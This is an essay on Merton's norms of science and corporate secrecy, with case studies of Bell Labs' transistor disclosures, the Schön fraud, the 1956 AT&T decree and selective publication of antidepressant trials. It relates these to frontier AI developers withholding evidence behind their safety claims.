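# Mertonian norms of science and corporate secrecy in AI research

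## Merton's four norms and the problem of company research

The Mertonian norms are four rules of conduct that the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described in 1942 as the ethos of modern science. Under these norms, scientists share their findings, judge claims by impersonal criteria, answer to institutions that keep private gain from shaping results, and test their colleagues' claims before accepting them. Sociologists have argued ever since about whether scientists follow these rules and whether they should. The norms are still a common starting point for asking why a stranger's scientific claim deserves belief.

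Company research fits Merton's norms badly. A firm that pays for a discovery usually wants to own it, and may have good reasons to keep it secret. In artificial intelligence, this conflict now matters to people far outside the field, because the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) once published much of their research and now keep much of it secret. They withhold some of the evidence behind their safety claims, which are statements that a model's risks are low enough, or its safeguards good enough, for a given use.

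### The four norms

Merton wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) when governments were attacking science, and several of his examples come from Nazi Germany. He took the goal of science to be extending certified knowledge and asked which rules of behaviour serve that goal. These rules had not been written down as a code, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and the things that made them indignant.

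Merton's norm of universalism requires that claims be judged by "preestablished impersonal criteria", whoever makes them. He noted that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia, whose inventor, Fritz Haber, was born Jewish. Universalism also applies to who may take part in science. When the Royal Society tried to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who did early work on population statistics, Charles II rebuked the fellows and told them to admit any more such tradesmen they could find. Many journals now follow the same norm by hiding authors' names from referees.

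Merton called his next norm "communism", in quotation marks; most later writers call it communalism. Findings belong to the scientific community, and the finder must communicate them: "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm; full and open communication its enactment." The community enforces the norm by awarding credit on publication. Merton's example of an offender is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Later commentators considered Cavendish selfish, though nobody suspected him of a bad motive. Merton also foresaw the conflict with business. He cited an 1897 American court decision holding that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public, and he judged communalism incompatible with treating technology as private property.

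By disinterestedness, Merton meant "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". Readers misunderstand this norm more often than the others because it sounds like a demand that scientists be unusually virtuous. Merton saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was virtually absent from science because fellow experts could check the work, for instance by repeating a published experiment, so scientists had little to gain by cheating. His belief about how rare fraud is now looks wrong, but he may still be right about what deters it. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, also interprets Merton's norm as a feature of institutions rather than a personal trait.

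Merton argued that the controls behind this norm work because scientists mostly answer to one another. Doctors and lawyers, by contrast, serve lay clients who cannot judge the service. He expected scientists to find reasons to evade the rules if they came to deal mainly with laymen. A developer that presents its test results to customers, investors and legislators is dealing mainly with laymen.

Organized skepticism, the last of the four, requires "the temporary suspension of judgment and the detached scrutiny of beliefs" before the community accepts a claim. A familiar example is peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to other specialists, who look for mistakes before it is published. Merton wrote less about such procedures than about resistance to skepticism. Churches had once resisted it most, but he thought that by 1942 economic and political groups resisted it more, because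 they vaguely feared that it threatened the existing distribution of power. He also thought the conflict sharpened whenever an outside institution extended its control over science.

### How the norms depend on one another

If a laboratory announces a conclusion but withholds the result behind it, other researchers cannot repeat the work or look for flaws, so they cannot practice organized skepticism. The controls that Merton called disinterestedness also lapse, however scrupulous the laboratory's staff, because nobody can punish a slanted result if nobody can catch the error. Universalism fails too, because outsiders who cannot inspect the evidence can judge the claim only by the claimant's reputation, which the norm requires them to ignore.

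So the loss of disclosure weakens the other three norms, but disclosure alone does not guarantee them. An experiment that only one laboratory can afford to run may go untested for years even if every detail is published.

Merton argued that scientists give their discoveries to the community in exchange for recognition, the only property right in a discovery that the scientific community grants. Boyle's law, for example, bears Boyle's name, but anyone can use it. Because recognition is the whole reward and depends on publication, scientists care intensely about priority, the credit for being first to make a discovery public. This is why the supporters of Newton and Leibniz quarrelled for so long over who invented the calculus. Merton saw such quarrels as a normal product of a system in which people compete for esteem through discoveries that everyone gets to use. Economists have since analysed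 these incentives in detail.

A company can reward researchers with salary, shares and promotion for work that no outsider ever sees, and it may have strong reasons to forbid disclosure. The exchange of published findings for recognition from other scientists can then stop working even if the researchers' character has not changed.

### Do scientists follow the norms?

Ian Mitroff, then at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, could watch whether scientists gave up their favourite theories of the Moon's origin as the Apollo missions brought back rocks that bore on them. His *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) covers 42 of the most prestigious researchers in the programme over three and a half years. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, his account of the same project, which NASA partly funded, describes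 four rounds of interviews held between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16.

He asked the scientists which colleagues were most attached to a hypothesis and least likely to change their minds. The same three names kept coming up. He then had everyone rate those three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales, such as biased to impartial and rigid to flexible. The three were rated as biased, aggressive and rigid, but also as the most creative people in the programme. Over three years, their peers saw virtually no change in their positions.

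Almost all the scientists in Mitroff's sample laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer, and they defended bias. One argued that without bias, many sides of an argument would never be heard. Another admitted that a scientist gives less weight to data against his own position, but insisted that this was clearly different from cheating. Mitroff granted that many of these defences might be rationalizations, but he thought they were worth taking seriously as the rules by which working scientists actually operated.

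From this he built a list of counter-norms, opposite rules that scientists also follow and sometimes defend. Gilmore (2023), in *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, a set of university lecture notes, reproduces most of the table. Particularism, the counter-norm to universalism, means that the reception of a claim depends largely on who makes it. Interestedness, the counter-norm to disinterestedness, means serving one's own circle of colleagues. Under solitariness, the counter-norm to communalism, discoverers keep protective control over what they have found, and "secrecy thus becomes a necessary moral act". Mitroff held that science needs the tension between the norms and counter-norms. In a passage that Davis (2007) quoted on a mailing list, he warned that if any norm operated without restraint, "science would probably collapse".

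Merton's defenders reply that norms prescribe behavior rather than describe it. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who calls norms "standards by which actual behavior is judged". Merton had made the same point in 1942 about the First World War, when scientists on each side accused the other of nationalist bias. The accusation had force only because both sides accepted universalism. And if disinterestedness concerns controls on scientists rather than their feelings, the passion of forty geologists and physicists does not refute it.

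The reply works better for some counter-norms than for others. Mitroff argues that stubborn, partisan scientists arrive at sound knowledge by contesting one another's discoveries, which tests the claims on both sides. Commitment to a theory is compatible with this testing and may even drive it. But scientists can only contest results they can see. Keeping results secret for a few months before publication delays the testing, while permanent secrecy prevents it. A company that defends confidentiality by pointing out that academics are secretive too has to say whether it means temporary or permanent secrecy.

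*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) drew on a much larger and less specialised group than the 42 lunar scientists. It used survey answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career US scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. According to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, respondents reported how far they agreed with the norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists did. They widely endorsed the norms, but the conduct they reported fell well short, especially when they described other scientists' typical behaviour, which on average they saw as more counter-normative than normative.

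That last result records what scientists believe about one another, not how often misconduct occurs. People judge themselves leniently and hear gossip about rivals, so the truth about behaviour probably lies somewhere between the two reports. Still, a scientist who expects competitors to hoard their data has a reason to hoard too. The pattern does not seem peculiar to this sample. Gilmore (2023), in *Adherence to norms and counter-norms*, summarises a 2012 study by Kardash and Edwards of 63 science interns and their faculty mentors, in which the mentors rated the norms highly as ideals but thought that real scientists' behaviour reflected the counter-norms more. Academic science is therefore an imperfect standard for judging companies.

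Disinterestedness does worst of the four norms in these surveys. Gilmore also describes a small web survey by Macfarlane and Cheng (2008), who found strong support for sharing results and the least support for disinterestedness; many respondents fitted their research interests to the available funding. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* reports that small majorities supported communalism, universalism and organized skepticism, and that a small majority thought researchers should change their interests to get funding. For *Why researchers cut corners*, a researcher wrote twenty questions, five for each norm, and looked for groups of questions whose answers correlated. Ten questions remained, in three groups, none of which represented disinterestedness.

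The survey answers don't show that the norm of disinterestedness is dead, because the questions mostly concern personal detachment: whether scientists follow the money or let beliefs colour their work. Merton's norm concerns what happens afterwards, when colleagues check the results. A researcher may choose a topic entirely for the grant and still have the work reviewed by a referee with no stake in the answer. Surveys of attitudes provide little evidence about whether such referees exist.

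### Are the norms only talk?

Mulkay, in *Norms and ideology in science*, drew a harsher conclusion from evidence like Mitroff's. He argued that if scientists often depart from the norms, and if opposite rules guide their work just as well, then the norms are best understood as an ideology, an idealized picture of science that scientists developed and adopted although it did not match their practice. On this account, scientists use the norms to justify what they already want to do. A researcher who wants a rival's data can appeal to openness, while the rival can cite an equally respectable principle for withholding it.

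The norms surfaced in AI in much this way in late May 2024. Elon Musk was advertising jobs at xAI, the AI company he founded, which had just raised $6 billion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and also a professor at New York University, answered with a mock invitation to join if one could stand the boss. Musk asked what "science" LeCun had done in the past five years. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk's Latest Dust-Up* (2024), LeCun pointed to over 80 technical papers since January 2022.

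On the Tuesday LeCun went further and told another user, "if it's not published, it's definitely not science". Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*, LeCun then argued that research has to be correct, reproducible and described in enough detail, that the method may be flawed without publication and review, and that nobody will build on work they never hear about. He added that a researcher who turned unpublished work into a product might die rich, but also a bit bitter and largely forgotten. His posts cover communalism, organized skepticism and the exchange of findings for recognition.

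In *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1, Humanity*, Marcus sided with Musk on the definition. He argued that companies do plenty of science they never publish, that plenty of published work is poor, and that LeCun had confused publication with discovery. Merton is closer to Marcus than to LeCun on this point. Cavendish's unpublished findings were real discoveries, which is why people blamed him for withholding them. After the pushback, LeCun retreated to the more careful claim that science advances through verification, reproduction and improvement, and that research that stays wholly unpublished will probably have no impact.

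Even the careful version needs an amendment for AI, because a secret method can have enormous impact if a company builds it into a product that millions of people use. But outsiders cannot check the method unless the company gives them access. That part of LeCun's argument holds however one defines science.

Mulkay's reading still fits the episode quite well. The quarrel began over a job advertisement, in a market where by some estimates only a couple of hundred people had the most sought-after skills, and the freedom to publish had helped draw academics to companies such as Meta and Google. Marcus noted that LeCun was on Meta's payroll, and the principle LeCun defended also served his employer's interest. This is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to reject it, since under universalism the merit of an argument about reproducibility doesn't depend on who makes it. Mulkay's criticism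 does rule out treating the vocabulary of openness as evidence of openness. A developer can write at length about transparency without giving outsiders the access they need to check its results.

### Ziman and the rules of industrial science

John Ziman, a physicist who turned to the study of science, thought that company laboratories have their own rules. His book *Real Science* (2000), which *Post-Academic Science* (2009) quotes at length, sums up academic science by the acronym CUDOS: communalism, universalism, disinterestedness, originality and scepticism. Industrial science, "very schematically", is proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. The initials spell PLACE, and Ziman joked that good industrial science earns a researcher a place instead of kudos. Proprietary means that the knowledge has an owner, who need not make it public. The work is local because it addresses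 particular technical problems rather than general understanding, and authoritarian because researchers act under managers rather than as individuals. It is commissioned for a practical goal, and expert because researchers are hired to solve problems more than for their personal creativity.

Ziman's description, unlike Merton's list alone, explains how company research can be competent, even brilliant, while breaking nearly every norm: its managers have a different aim. A firm can tell whether a proprietary process works by running the factory. The problem arises when the firm asks outsiders to rely on a result they cannot test themselves.

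Ziman wrote that scientists who work for outside interests can usually be trusted to tell nothing but the truth, but are not bound to tell the whole truth. Employers and clients often prevent them from revealing a discovery or voicing a doubt that would put their statements in a very different light. A company's document may therefore mislead readers by leaving out a test, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Checking each sentence will not reveal this kind of error, so only someone who can see what the company left out can find it.

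So sharp a contrast is open to objections. In a comment on *Post-Academic Science*, a reader quotes the historian Steven Shapin, who was impressed that industrial and academic scientists both seem to want interesting work and some freedom in doing it. That is probably right about what scientists want, but Ziman's argument rests on who may stop them from publishing, which Shapin's observation doesn't address. Metapsychology's *Real Science* reports that Ziman thought PLACE now drives academic research as much as CUDOS does, and that he called the hybrid "post-academic" science. Whether a laboratory is open or closed therefore can't be settled just by whether it belongs to a university or a company, and has to be judged case by case.

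This report asks three questions about each of the nine cases that follow, from Bell Labs to the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The first is which norm is under strain. It is not always communalism, since an employee with a large shareholding may publish freely and still have a reason to shade a result. The second is what replaced the norm. Companies that give up publication usually offer a substitute, which may be internal review, a summary document, a regulator's inspection or access for an invited outsider. The third and hardest question is who could still find an error. That person would need to see the evidence, including any unflattering to the company, and be able to report a mistake without the company's permission.

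## Bell Labs: a company laboratory that published

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research subsidiary of the American telephone company AT&T, came closer to Merton's norms than almost any other company laboratory. Its scientists invented the transistor, worked out information theory and developed solar cells, and they published in ordinary scientific journals. AT&T could afford this because it was a very unusual business. Decades later, under another owner, one of the best-known frauds in modern physics took place there.

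### Why AT&T let its scientists publish

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, had very little competition. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which used Bell Labs research. A competitor that built a better telephone from a published Bell paper would therefore have had hardly any customers.

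The government tolerated AT&T's monopoly but regulated its profits. Under rate-of-return regulation, AT&T could charge prices that covered its costs and gave it a permitted return on its investment, so it could expect telephone subscribers to pay for its research eventually. The company was also big enough to fund research with uncertain results. When it founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would help with electric communication, and AT&T assumed that basic research would eventually produce something useful to some part of its system.

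Patents let AT&T publish without giving its inventions away. To get a patent, an inventor had to disclose the invention publicly, and could then stop others from using it without a license for 17 years. Before 1956, Bell charged licensees between 1% and 6% of the net sales price. A federal investigation in 1934 counted 9,255 patents that Bell owned or controlled, of which it used 4,225.

Publishing also helped Bell Labs recruit. The economist Richard Nelson studied the laboratory around 1960 for the RAND Corporation. In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), he argued that many outstanding scientists thought industrial research would prostitute their heritage. They disliked being told what to study and having their work judged by a few supervisors instead of a wide jury of peers. Bell avoided both, and hired people who would not have worked in any other industrial laboratory. Nelson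 thought only the best universities matched its publications in quantity and quality. Its salaries were not particularly high by industrial standards, but AT&T was in effect also offering its scientists the recognition that, on Merton's account, scientists receive in exchange for published findings.

Nelson drew much of this from Bell's own scientists and administrators, and he remarked that the organization liked to boast. He also described limits on researchers' freedom. Managers steered research mainly through hiring (there were no geneticists and few organic chemists), and they eventually asked scientists who strayed too far to come back or leave. Even Karl Jansky, whose work at Bell began radio astronomy, had to change subjects. Nor was Bell Labs ever open throughout. The freedom Nelson described belonged to a research staff of about 500, roughly 15% of the laboratory's scientists and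 engineers. The rest developed equipment for the telephone system or the military, and Bell Labs also ran Sandia, a laboratory that developed nuclear weapons.

### What Bell shared about the transistor, and when

A transistor amplifies or switches an electric current, which previously required a bulky, fragile vacuum tube. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got the first one to work on 16 December 1947, using two gold contacts pressed onto a small slab of germanium. They demonstrated it to the laboratory's managers a week later. The museum's *The Surface State Job* adds that patent attorneys began documenting the work within days of Christmas.

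The public heard nothing for another six months, probably in part because Bell did not file for patents until June 1948. Bell also faced the risk that the military would classify the device. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), Bell's research director, Ralph Bown, showed the transistor to a group of officers on 23 June and told them the press would see the same demonstration the following week. He deliberately did not ask permission, so that anyone who wanted the invention kept secret would have to say so. Some officers did favour secrecy, but nobody spoke up.

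Bell held its press conference on 30 June, and by mid-July the *Physical Review* had published three short papers by Bardeen, Brattain and their colleague William Shockley. A group at Purdue University had been working towards the same goal. According to PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999), group member Seymour Benzer came to a technical demonstration on 20 July and told Brattain, "We had no idea of this." The six months of silence had protected Bell's priority as well as its patents, and ended with papers that any physicist could read and check for errors.

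Manufacturers could not learn from the published physics how to make reliable transistors. Workers built the early ones by hand, and Nelson reports that their performance was likely to change if someone slammed a door. The design Bell announced in 1948 had almost no commercial impact in its first decade, as Riordan and Hoddeson (1997) point out in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*. The industry grew instead from the junction transistor, which Shockley had conceived in January 1948, five months before the press conference. He spent most of 1949 writing a book that described its principles, and Bell announced the invention in 1951, by which time it could build a reliable one.

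Bell released the manufacturing knowledge in stages and charged for it. The electronics magazine EEJournal reports that about 300 people attended a five-day symposium on transistor physics and device characteristics in September 1951. Only US citizens with military clearance could attend. In SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, a participant remembers infectious enthusiasm at the talks, but also that visitors saw very little of the device and process laboratories because they "weren't yet patent partners."

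A company paid $25,000 as an advance on royalties to become a partner. In April 1952 more than 100 representatives of the paying companies returned for a second symposium, which lasted eight or nine days. The Computer History Museum's *1952* puts the number of companies at 40 (PBS counts 26) and says the visit included Western Electric's new transistor plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania. At the symposium, Bell explained how to make transistors, including a method of purifying germanium that it had kept to itself for almost two years. The proceedings filled two volumes, which engineers called "Mother Bell's Cookbook". According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*, they were at first classified on national security grounds and came out later.

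Bell Labs did not tell even its paying partners everything at once. At a third symposium, Carl Frosch of Bell Labs spoke on diffusion, a way of introducing impurities into silicon, but said little about using a layer of silicon dioxide to protect the surface, because Bell was still applying for a patent on it. According to the Electrochemical Society (2007), the method later reached Shockley, who had by then left to start his own semiconductor company, in a preprint from Western Electric's patent licensing engineer. He found it in the mail when he came home from collecting his Nobel Prize.

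Bell published its scientific results, sold its manufacturing know-how, and withheld its newest processes until its patent lawyers were ready. This strained communalism, since firms that wanted to manufacture transistors had to wait about four years and pay. It did little harm to organized skepticism, because physicists who doubted that germanium could amplify a signal had three papers and a live demonstration as evidence.

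Bell had mixed motives for selling the knowledge. PBS (1999) explains that Mervin Kelly, who ran the laboratory, wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly, because the government was suing AT&T for monopoly. He also thought that many laboratories would improve the transistor faster than one, and that AT&T would eventually benefit.

### The 1956 decree

The government had filed its suit in January 1949, accusing AT&T of monopolizing telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. It wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied hard for AT&T. After the Eisenhower administration took office in 1953, the Attorney General invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury, and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. A consent decree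 settled the case in January 1956. It broadly followed AT&T's offer but set stiffer terms for existing patents. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of them free of charge, license later patents for reasonable royalties, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left the telephone equipment monopoly intact.

It turned out to help inventors elsewhere considerably. Watzinger and colleagues counted how often later patents by other companies cited Bell's, since a patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the suit began with 70,180 patents from other owners that came from the same year and technical class and that other inventors had cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were cited at nearly the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began to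 receive more citations than the matched group in 1955, when news of the likely terms was already getting out.

On this comparison, the decree increased citations to a Bell patent from other companies by about 0.020 a year between 1955 and 1960, or 17% above the roughly 0.115 it would otherwise have received. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those from large, established companies rose by about 6%. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT had separate patent agreements with Bell and so gained nothing from the decree. Their citations to Bell patents did not rise, which makes it unlikely that the overall increase occurred simply because Bell's fields had become more popular.

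The economists also valued the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives $5.8 billion, from the published version of their paper. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made any of the additional inventions without the free licence. Citations are also a rough measure, since patent examiners add some of them. The 17% increase seems fairly robust. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, removed every transistor patent from the sample and still found an increase of about that size.

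In the published version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, the industry the suit was about, but none within it. Bell's operating companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made, so a free licence for telephone technology was worth little. In other industries, where Bell owned patents but sold no products, the licences helped newcomers.

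Nagler and colleagues applied the same method to the transistor licences of 1952. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to matched patents, and did not rise further when the decree cut the licence fee to zero four years later. From this they infer that access mattered more than price. The sample is small, at 72 patents, and hardly any invention of the period is a fair match for the transistor. Nagler and colleagues also admit that they can't fully separate the effect of the licence from that of the training that came with it, or tell whether the later inventions would eventually have been made anyway.

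Both studies measure how much other people used Bell's knowledge, which is one benefit of communalism. They provide little evidence about whether anyone would have noticed if that knowledge had been wrong. A different and much more embarrassing episode at Bell Labs tested this.

### Jan Hendrik Schön

The Bell System broke up in 1984 after another antitrust suit, and by the late 1990s Bell Labs belonged to the equipment maker Lucent Technologies. Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist, worked there from 1998. He and colleagues reported that organic materials, which usually conduct electricity poorly, could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. The method was to put a thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide on a crystal and apply a strong voltage across the layer to change the amount of charge at the crystal's surface.

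Other laboratories tried for two years to repeat the results and could not. At first, their failures could be explained by the difficulty of the technique. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that Arthur Ramirez at Los Alamos and others were getting insulating layers that withstood about 15 million volts per centimetre. Schön's averaged 23 million, and by one estimate the superconductivity needed as much as 80 million. The machine that made his layers was in his old doctoral laboratory at the University of Konstanz, not at Bell Labs.

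Schön had about twenty co-authors, but almost none of them took part in the measurements. Some supplied materials, such as the very pure crystals that Christian Kloc grew. Schön made nearly all the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. No colleague witnessed any of the most important physical results. His senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, asked for additional data and experimental details, and later conceded that this hadn't been enough. Arthur Hebard of the University of Florida and others could not understand why Batlogg never went to Konstanz to watch.

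Cherry Ann Murray, who directed physical science research at Bell Labs, said managers learned of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, recalled that the laboratory's internal review used to be far stricter than a university's, and thought that some of the old procedures had been forgotten or abandoned. The journals' referees also approved the papers. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, defended the referees, saying they have to assume good faith.

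The graphs in Schön's papers exposed his misconduct. Any real measurement contains noise, small random fluctuations that differ every time, even when the same person measures the same device twice. Curves for different materials should therefore never share the same fluctuations. In April and May 2002, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, physicists including Charles Lieber at Harvard, Paul McEuen and Lydia Sohn noticed that Schön's articles reused data and graphs. Durrani (2002), in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*, traces the first suspicions to similar graphs in two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Physicists both inside and outside Bell Labs alerted managers.

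In late May the managers formed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. One of the other four members worked at Bell Labs and another at a Lucent spin-off. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations about 25 papers. The committee sorted the allegations into three groups: data that Schön had substituted from elsewhere, data too precise to be real, and results that contradicted known physics.

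When they asked for the raw data, they learned that Schön had deleted nearly all of it, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory. He had kept no proper laboratory records. The devices had been broken, lost or thrown away, and the Konstanz machine no longer produced layers of the claimed quality. But early electronic drafts of the papers survived at Bell Labs and still contained the numbers plotted in the graphs.

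In Schön's paper on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, two curves supposedly showed different amounts of charge, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. A preprint on the insulating layers contained statistics so smooth that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them. He replaced part of the data in a paper on carbon-60 with a mathematical function and later told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

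The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. Six others were troubling but unproven, and two had no clear connection with a publication. Schön admitted mistakes but insisted that he had seen the effects. The committee couldn't determine whether he had, because there was nothing left to test. Bell Labs fired him in September 2002, released the 127-page report and withdrew six US patent applications.

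Beasley and colleagues on the committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct, then asked whether each had taken enough responsibility for work that carried their names. They found no accepted standard, so they made up a minimal one that weighed a person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. They rejected the idea that every author answers for everything. By this standard the co-authors had mostly done their duty, but in one case the committee said it was not qualified to decide. According to Physics Today, the doubt concerned Batlogg, who had acted properly once people brought him specific concerns but might have demanded much stronger checks on such extraordinary claims.

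### If the work had stayed inside Bell Labs

No one can know whether Schön would have been caught if his work had not been published, but the way he was caught offers some guidance. The first doubts arose when other laboratories failed to replicate his results, which they could attempt only because they knew what he claimed. The decisive clue came from comparing figures across his papers. A manager at Bell Labs could have made the same comparison with internal reports, and some of Schön's colleagues there did raise the alarm. But those in charge had known of problems for months and accepted the more charitable explanation. This should worry anyone who relies on a company's internal review, as AI developers now do for some of their safety claims.

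A company can also test research without publishing it, by trying to build the product. Lucent could not have sold transistors that didn't exist, so secret research of this kind would probably have failed eventually. But I suspect it would have looked like a disappointing technology rather than a fraud. With the machine in Konstanz and the raw data gone, a manager could easily have concluded that the method was too delicate and moved the money elsewhere, and Schön might have kept his job. He might also never have started the fraud, since he would have had much less fame to gain without famous journals.

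Peer reviewers caught none of Schön's misconduct. The much larger number of later readers helped, because some had wasted months on the experiments and had good reason to look closely. But they could see only the published papers. McEuen, who had found the duplicated curves, was shocked to learn that Schön had also fabricated data. Uncovering the fabrication required the draft files, which only Bell Labs could hand over. Schön obeyed communalism in that he published constantly, but his raw data and methods were as hidden as any trade secret.

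Bell Labs responded by requiring scientists to archive their computer records, with changes struck out rather than erased, and to post every manuscript on an internal server for colleagues to criticize.

### Why other companies stopped publishing

By Schön's time, the old bargain between American companies and open science had weakened. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 publications by companies between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. It took citations in a company's own patents as evidence that the company was using its research in its inventions, and citations in rivals' patents as evidence that the research was helping competitors. Firms produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. A 2020 draft of the paper adds that both kinds of citation became more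 common over the period but that rivals' citations grew faster. By 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*, only a fifth of the $337 billion that US businesses spent on research and development went to research.

AT&T fits this account very well. It could use discoveries throughout the telephone system, and nobody else could do much with them in its home market. After 1956 the decree kept AT&T out of the industries where newcomers were using its patents, so their success took no customers from it. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) finds a similar pattern in the 1920s and 1930s, when the firms most likely to invest in science were large and operated in concentrated industries. Their research also made up for that of American universities, which lagged behind the frontier in the fields the firms needed.

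Competition explains only part of the retreat. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) finds that inventions from universities and public institutes substitute for companies' own and reduce their demand for internal research. On this view, some firms gave up science because they could get the results elsewhere.

Publications are an awkward measure here, however, because a company disappears from the journals whether it closes its laboratory or keeps it open but forbids it to publish. Frontier developers have mostly done the second. They do a great deal of research because it feeds directly into their products, and they keep much of it from competitors who could use it just as directly. The incentive that Arora and colleagues describe discourages publication more than research at these companies.

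AI companies also lack most of what made openness easy for AT&T. They have no captive customers, and no regulator lets them recover research costs from subscribers. They sell similar products to the same buyers, and a rival can build on a published method, as OpenAI did with the transformer design that Google's researchers described in 2017. Patents probably protect them less well than they protected Bell, because it is harder for an outsider to find out how a competitor trained a model than to take apart a transistor. No antitrust decree requires them to license what they know.

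The condition AI companies share with Bell Labs is the need to recruit scientists, and for some years this pushed them towards publishing. But Bell paid ordinary industrial salaries and relied on scientific freedom to attract people. An AI company that can offer researchers a fortune in shares has less need to let them publish.

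## Drug trials: what companies left unpublished

Drug companies have continued to publish research. Doctors choose treatments partly based on journal articles, so companies have a strong incentive to publish good results. But a company usually runs many trials, and until the 2000s it could largely decide which of them doctors would read about. Papers selected this way can badly mislead readers even if each one is accurate.

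Suppose a company tests a useless drug against a placebo, or dummy pill, in forty trials. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. On average, two of the forty trials will meet that standard by chance, and one of those two will favour the drug. If the company publishes only that trial, a referee can check every number in the paper without finding a mistake.

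### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

To measure the effect of selective publication, researchers need a list that includes the unpublished trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines sold in the United States, keeps one. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application, and must state beforehand which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. When it applies for approval, it reports the results for that outcome using the planned analysis, and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

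Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the agency. Some of the reviews were on its website, and colleagues had obtained the others under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched the journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find it.

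| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Among the published trials, 48 of 51 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files.

The 94% reflects both unpublished trials and misreporting, because eleven of the papers presented a trial as a success when the FDA had not. Of the 40 papers that agreed with the FDA, 37 were positive, which is still about 93%. Leaving trials unpublished was enough to make a drug class that succeeded in half its trials appear to succeed in nearly all of them. Misreporting also raised the share, which would have been 73% (37 of 51) if the eleven papers had reported what the FDA found. In all eleven trials, the result on the main outcome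 named in the protocol was not significant. Nine of the papers left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

Turner and colleagues also compared how well the drugs appeared to work. They used a standard measure of effect size, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA record, so the published figure was 32% too high. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving trials out therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way the journal articles reported their results accounts for the rest.

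When Turner and colleagues pooled all the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs still beat the placebo, so the missing trials are not evidence that antidepressants don't work. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld those trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA's reviewers knew about the failures when they approved the drugs, while doctors who relied on journals did not. Organized skepticism therefore failed in the scientific literature even though it was operating inside a government agency.

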